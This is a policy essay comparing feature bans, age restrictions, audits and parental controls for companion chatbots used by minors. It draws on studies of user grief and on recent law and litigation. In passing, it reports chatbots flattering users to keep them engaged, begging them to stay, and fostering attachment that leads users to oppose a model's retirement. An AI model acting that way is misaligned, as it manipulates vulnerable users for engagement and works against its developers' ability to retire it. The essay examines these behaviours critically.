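People can react very differently to the same change. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied Reddit posts and found that many users thought of their companion as separate from the company running it. Those who blamed the company often believed that the real companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and tried to get it back by reloading old conversations, looking for workarounds and asking other users for help. One user, who knew that each attempt would fail, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

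Users who thought the loss was permanent more often looked back on the relationship and came to accept that it was over. Those who had ended it themselves showed the most closure. One made rules against going back, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement character, and stressed the importance of not facing the loss alone.

The posts don't show that finality causes acceptance, so they don't establish that companies should make every ending final. People who ask for help with a fix believe that one exists, and people who have accepted a loss may stop posting. Those who choose to leave may also be more ready to go.

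If it does, feature bans and age restrictions both have a problem. A feature ban leaves the character in place, so a teenager can keep trying to bring back its old personality. Under an age restriction, she can regain access when she turns 18, or sooner if she enters a false date of birth, so a company can't honestly tell a 17-year-old that her companion is gone forever.

This seems to conflict with the finding that an option to go back reduces expected mourning. Both findings could hold if being able to restore a companion comforts people, while only hoping to restore it keeps them trying to get it back. If the restoration is temporary, users could also lose the companion twice, as some GPT-4o users did. A company legally required to remove a feature should therefore avoid hinting that the feature might return.

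### Does distress prove harm?

Distress at losing a chatbot shows only that someone was attached to it. Kirk and colleagues, for example, measured separation distress but found no harm to mental health on average. Some people still treat the protests as evidence that the chatbots were dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that an emotionally attuned model can lead users to oppose its retirement, and who treated the attachment itself as a safety concern.

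Users' grief at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether it was harming or helping them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine various losses. The users rated how much they would mourn at 64 out of 100 for Replika and 75 for a pet, yet few people would conclude that pets are bad for their owners. Users make the opposite mistake when they take their grief as proof that a chatbot was good for them. A girl might cry on the first night whether she had lost her only source of comfort or a habit that ruined her sleep.

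Telling them apart would require a comparison over some months with similar girls who kept their chatbots. Signs of dependence can appear long before users lose a feature or their access. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another considered spending money they didn't really have on a new companion.

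The distress still counts against the rule, even if the attachment was harmful. It falls mainly on people who are already attached when the rule takes effect. A child who starts using chatbots in 2028, and never uses one that says it loves her, has no such bond to lose. The distress is therefore a good reason to help current users through the change, but a weak reason to keep the feature for everyone who comes later.

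### What could make the change easier

Advance notice has the most direct experimental support. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, and the warning had a larger effect on those who were more attached. But losing a companion after a year is very different from reaching the end of an experiment. The companion app Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before it shut down, and many still described the loss as a death. Notice is easy to give and probably helps a little, though it also gives teenagers time to find another service.

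The effects of phasing out a feature or a user's access are untested. Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day before it closed their chats, but no one compared this with a sudden closure. Reducing the time first might give teenagers a chance to find other things to do. Slowly making the character colder seems riskier, because they might think it was losing interest in them.

Many users want to keep their chat histories, but nobody has tested whether exporting them reduces distress. Do and colleagues found that users' immediate reactions were worse on several measures when companies offered no practical help with the transition. They grouped exports, refunds, farewells and mental health resources together, so it is unclear which mattered. Namvarpour and colleagues report that one Reddit user said a character recreated elsewhere wouldn't feel like the same companion. An export could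 also make it easier to move to a service with weaker safeguards. Character.AI let teenagers read their old chats, which preserves the memories without giving them a file designed for restarting the relationship.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed endings in which the companion says goodbye and reviews what the user has learned about dealing with people. The researchers haven't shown that these prototypes work. A farewell from the companion might comfort a teenager, but it might also strengthen her belief that someone is leaving her.

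Giving users a route to human help is also untested, but it has the strongest case because expressions of suicidal thoughts increased after the changes that Do and colleagues studied. After Replika's update, volunteer moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. A company that closes its chats to teenagers should at least provide such links itself before the closure. It could also offer a randomly chosen half of the teenagers a conversation with a counsellor, then ask all of them a month later whether they had someone to talk to.

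## Feature bans and age restrictions compared

None of the studies described so far tested a feature ban against an age restriction. Researchers would have to randomly assign some teenagers to lose access to a chatbot and others to use a toned-down version, then follow both groups and record what else they started using. Without such a trial, we can compare the two rules by the conditions each needs to work. A feature ban works only if lawmakers pick features that cause harm and companies remove them. An age restriction doesn't require anyone to know which features are harmful, but it fails if minors get past the age check or find another chatbot that is just as bad.

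### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company bars under-18s from its chatbot. Its age check catches 90 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of those it catches move to an equally risky service. The age restriction then removes this much of minors' exposure:

0.90 × (1 − 0.40) = 54 per cent

Now suppose the company keeps its young users but has to remove certain features. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and those features cause half of the harm. The feature ban then removes this much of the harm:

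0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent

If harm is proportional to exposure, the age restriction does better than the feature ban. But changing just one assumption can reverse this ranking, as the table shows.

| Changed assumption | Harm removed by the age restriction | Harm removed by the feature ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 40% |
| 60% of the barred minors move, not 40% | 36% | 40% |
| The services they move to are twice as risky | 18% | 40% |
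| The services they move to are a quarter as risky | 81% | 40% |
| The banned features cause 70% of the harm, not 50% | 54% | 56% |
| Companies comply perfectly | 54% | 50% |

Even with perfect compliance, the feature ban would not outperform the age restriction, and the age restriction would do worse only if the age check missed more than a third of minors. Regulators can test both the compliance rate and the share of minors the check misses. The least-known values are how much of the harm the features cause, where barred teenagers would go, and how risky those places are.

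Kirk and colleagues' trial can't supply the first of these, because it found no average harm to divide between the features and other causes. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, also found little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the population.

Teenagers barred from one chatbot could move to a better or worse one. Some of the small roleplay sites that recruited Character.AI's users were clearly worse. But JCOTS cites a test of 25 chatbots in which researchers simulated teenagers in health emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for companion chatbots. A teenager who moved from a companion app to ChatGPT might therefore be safer in a crisis, though the test doesn't show whether they would become less attached.

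Both results in the example are probably too high. The most attached teenagers are likely to search hardest for a replacement, and they may also suffer much of the harm. A feature ban could also drive some teenagers to other services if they dislike the colder chatbot. If the ban protects only the minors whom the age check identifies, its result falls from 40 to 36 per cent (0.90 × 0.40).

The example also leaves out benefits. Suppose minors' benefits from the chatbot are worth 60 units for every 100 units of harm, and a quarter of the benefits depend on the banned features. If the teenagers who move get the same benefits elsewhere, the two rules compare like this:

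Age restriction: 54 − (0.54 × 60) ≈ 22 units of net gain

Feature ban: 40 − (0.80 × 0.25 × 60) = 28 units of net gain

The feature ban is now the better option, although it removes less harm than the age restriction. This calculation is relevant to readers impressed by the Reddit users who rehearsed difficult conversations, but not to those who think chatbots do teenagers almost no good.

### What a mistake about age costs

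If an age check wrongly classifies an adult as a minor, she loses access to the whole product under an age restriction, but only to some of its features under a feature ban. How much she loses depends on the ban's wording. New York's broad wording, for example, might stop a companion chatbot from playing the interviewer when she practises for a job interview.

Because mistakes cost adults less under a feature ban, a company can afford a stricter age check. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the check caught 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and wrongly restricted 45,000 adults. Suppose a stricter cut-off caught 97,000 minors but wrongly restricted 180,000 adults. For each extra minor it caught, it would restrict about 19 more adults:

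(180,000 − 45,000) ÷ (97,000 − 90,000) ≈ 19

That might be a fair trade if adults went without flattery until they verified their age with a selfie, but it is much harder to justify if they all lost the product.

A minor whom a company mistakes for an adult gets the full product under either rule. She then has only the protections the company gives all users, which is one reason JCOTS recommends crisis protocols for users of all ages. An age restriction could weaken those protections if a company that has officially barred children stops designing for those who get in anyway.

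### Why New York's law uses both rules

If a feature ban covers only the minors a company knows about, the company has a reason not to learn which users are minors. New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), removes that reason by making the limited chatbot the default and letting adults lift the limits by passing an age check.

The Business Council argued that the bill contradicted itself, because it defined a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18 yet in effect required an age check for everyone. The two provisions are compatible, since a company must satisfy both before it offers the features. But the objection has some force in practice, because the listed features include giving opinions, which adults expect from a chatbot. Most companies will probably want to check adults' ages rather than leave them with the limited version.

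A company could instead skip age checks and give everyone the limited version. An April 2026 version of the California Assembly's *AB 2023* (2026) would have companies either verify ages or apply the protections to all users.

If the features were limited for everyone, nobody would have to send a selfie to prove their age, and a 14-year-old would gain nothing by lying about hers. The limits would also protect adults, on whom researchers have measured most of the effects. But in the million-user example, they would cover the 10,000 minors who passed the age check and also restrict another 855,000 adults, or about 86 for each extra minor.

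Whether that is too many depends on the feature. Adults would lose little from a ban on chatbots begging them to stay, since such pleas made participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments want to quit the app much more. A ban on chatbots playing romantic partners would take away something adults had chosen. As a compromise, JCOTS suggests that every chatbot start without simulated empathy or romance, and that users create an account to turn such behaviour on. Minors' accounts would have it off by default. Adults would avoid a strict age check, but a teenager could open an adult's account.

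It can also be hard to tell a feature ban from an age restriction. California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have kept minors from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. ITIF welcomed the veto and describes the bill as a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025) that it targeted the most harmful characteristics, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools. The bill was a feature ban if companies can build a companion that is reliably incapable of the listed behaviour, but if they can't, it would have kept minors out altogether.

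### Free speech

Courts could strike down either kind of rule under the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to restrict speech. They haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that it was. In May 2025 the federal judge declined to hold that at such an early stage, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule. JCOTS points out that courts have upheld a right to listen as well as a right to speak, so users' rights could decide later cases even if chatbots have none.

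Supporters of age restrictions can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires porn sites to check users' ages. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Arkansas for Restrictive Social Media Laws* (2025) reported that the ruling would probably lead to more such laws. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important aim and not to burden much more speech than it needs to. Restrictions on the content of speech usually face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and the narrowest possible means.

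The Court chose the easier test because states may keep sexual material that is obscene for minors away from them, and the age check burdened adults only incidentally. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot isn't obscene, and in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, refusing to let states create a new category of speech that they could keep from children. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would therefore be harder to defend than an age check for porn. ITIF adds that such bans cut off adults who can't verify their age or want to stay anonymous.

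Lower courts may extend *Paxton* anyway. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in favour of Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis call the decision a moral panic and complain that courts are applying *Paxton* well beyond porn. Both oppose the ruling, but if they are right about the trend, age restrictions on chatbots have a better chance in court than the video game case suggests.

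Unlike an age restriction, a feature ban leaves minors with access to the chatbot, but it comes closer to telling a company what its product may say. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that platforms know can be harmful, finding that it probably prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). But the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice, a trade group for Meta and other technology companies, had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

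Neither decision applies straightforwardly to chatbots. A feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot produces the sentences that New York's law restricts. The law's clause on opinions looks especially vulnerable to legal challenge because it restricts statements based on their content. The ban on claiming to be human should be easier to defend, since governments can already punish companies for deceiving customers about what they are buying. *Paxton* most directly supports the ban on sexually explicit material.

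Nobody appears to have sued over a state chatbot law yet, but a social media case could affect New York's. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that NetChoice is challenging New York's SAFE for Kids Act on First Amendment grounds. The chatbot law takes its permitted age-check methods from that act. If a court blocked the act's rules on age checks, chatbot companies could still use the chatbot law's fallback, a "reasonable age assurance method". A ruling that age checks themselves violate adults' rights would threaten the chatbot law more seriously.

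Reminders that a chatbot is a machine raise a different question, because they require companies to speak. NetChoice is also challenging New York's mental health warnings for social media, arguing that the state can't make companies deliver its "preferred message". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. Chatbot reminders are probably easier to defend, since courts more readily let governments require plain factual disclosures. A chatbot plainly isn't human, but researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers.

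### California's risk assessments and audits

Under the version of California's SB 1119 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026, companies would have until July 2027 to assess how likely their own companion chatbots are to harm children of different ages, using data from actual use as well as published research. They would then have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and document them. An independent auditor would check their compliance every year.

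A duty to reduce risks suits a problem whose causes are uncertain. For example, a company's records might show that 13-year-olds stayed up later whenever its chatbot promised "one more thing" at bedtime. New York's list of forbidden features may not cover that promise, but the duty would require the company to address it. If the company found no danger in the chatbot saying "I think", it could keep the phrase.

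The bill's wording on flattery was also more careful than New York's. It targeted "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning those that validate the user mainly to keep her engaged, and do so enough to impair her judgement or choices. Congratulating a girl on a good mark would be allowed. ITIF still objects to both bills, because people disagree about what counts as sycophancy and some would apply the word to "please" and "thank you". It adds that users prefer agreeable chatbots. That preference is weak evidence that agreeableness benefits them, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiments the flattering chatbot also made people less willing to apologise.

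Audits also have weaknesses. An auditor can easily confirm that a company wrote an assessment but may struggle to judge whether a "reasonable" step was enough. For psychological harm, the bill counted only severe harm that was reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". A company might argue that this excludes an unusually lonely boy, though he may be most at risk. Physical harm, which would include suicide attempts, didn't have to meet the same standard.

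Audits would also come late. The bill gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write the audit rules, and the audit requirement would take effect 180 days after that, possibly in mid-2028. New York's ban starts about 18 months earlier. The audit reports would be confidential, but the attorney general could share them with researchers who agreed to keep them confidential, and other researchers could apply for anonymised data. The audits could provide some of the values missing from the invented example, such as how often chatbots break the rules.

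JCOTS recommends something similar for Virginia. Companies would file risk assessments with the state's behavioural health department and report harmful incidents. JCOTS argues for acting before the science is settled because, with social media, companies' voluntary promises mostly failed and researchers couldn't get the data they needed. It accepts that a law could have unintended consequences, so it would review the results after a year.

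In addition to audits, California's package of laws, which Newsom signed in September, limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The July version of SB 1119 limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day in total unless a parent changed the settings. ITIF opposes legal time limits, partly because children can open several accounts. The evidence for the limits also isn't strong. Heavier users of ChatGPT did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but the trial didn't assign them to use it more, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes.

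Common Sense Media has backed both states' approaches. It helped develop New York's bill, and its founder, Jim Steyer, called the result "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", as Levy reports. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026), he praised AB 2023 and SB 1119 for targeting the design of products that companies build "to keep kids hooked". His two positions are consistent if the aim is to make companies change their products through whatever law a legislature will pass, but they don't help another state decide which approach works better.

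### Parental controls

ITIF would leave most of these decisions to parents. It argues that parents know how mature their child is, and that a feature that harms one child may help another. One family might turn off rewards for daily use, while another might limit flattery or set a bedtime. ITIF does support requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and it wants Congress to pay for more research on children.

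Some companies already offer such controls. JCOTS reports that Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot only if a parent turns it on, and that Meta lets parents block particular AI characters. Google also prevents its chatbot from acting as a companion to minors or expressing personal needs. This is effectively a voluntary feature ban, so a general-purpose chatbot can evidently operate under one. But the public has little information about how well these safeguards work.

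JCOTS's main objection is that parents have to find and manage different settings on every product. Controls that parents must switch on also do nothing for children whose parents don't know about the chatbot. In the Australian survey, this was true of more than half of the companion users.

Strict default settings avoid this problem because they stay in place even if a parent knows nothing about them. JCOTS recommends them for minors' accounts, with parents free to loosen them. *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, from the advocacy group ARI, proposes a similar national rule. Chatbots would answer minors in plain language, without expressing emotions or promising loyalty, unless a verified guardian changed the setting. Companies could make a more humanlike style the default if the Federal Trade Commission found that they had tested it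 thoroughly.

ARI points to research showing that most people keep default settings. That is probably truest of settings people don't care about, and a boy who wants his favourite character back has a strong reason to change the setting. Requiring a guardian's approval makes this harder, but the company then has to verify the guardian. It also has to know that the boy is a minor, so defaults for minors don't avoid the problem of age checks.

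Involving parents can be a risk. Under the July version of SB 1119, if a child appeared to be at substantial risk of harm, the company would by default alert a parent within 12 hours if the parent's account was linked to the child's. The company would have to tell children in advance that this could happen. An alert might get a suicidal girl help the same night, but the advance warning might also stop a boy from telling the chatbot that he is afraid of his father.
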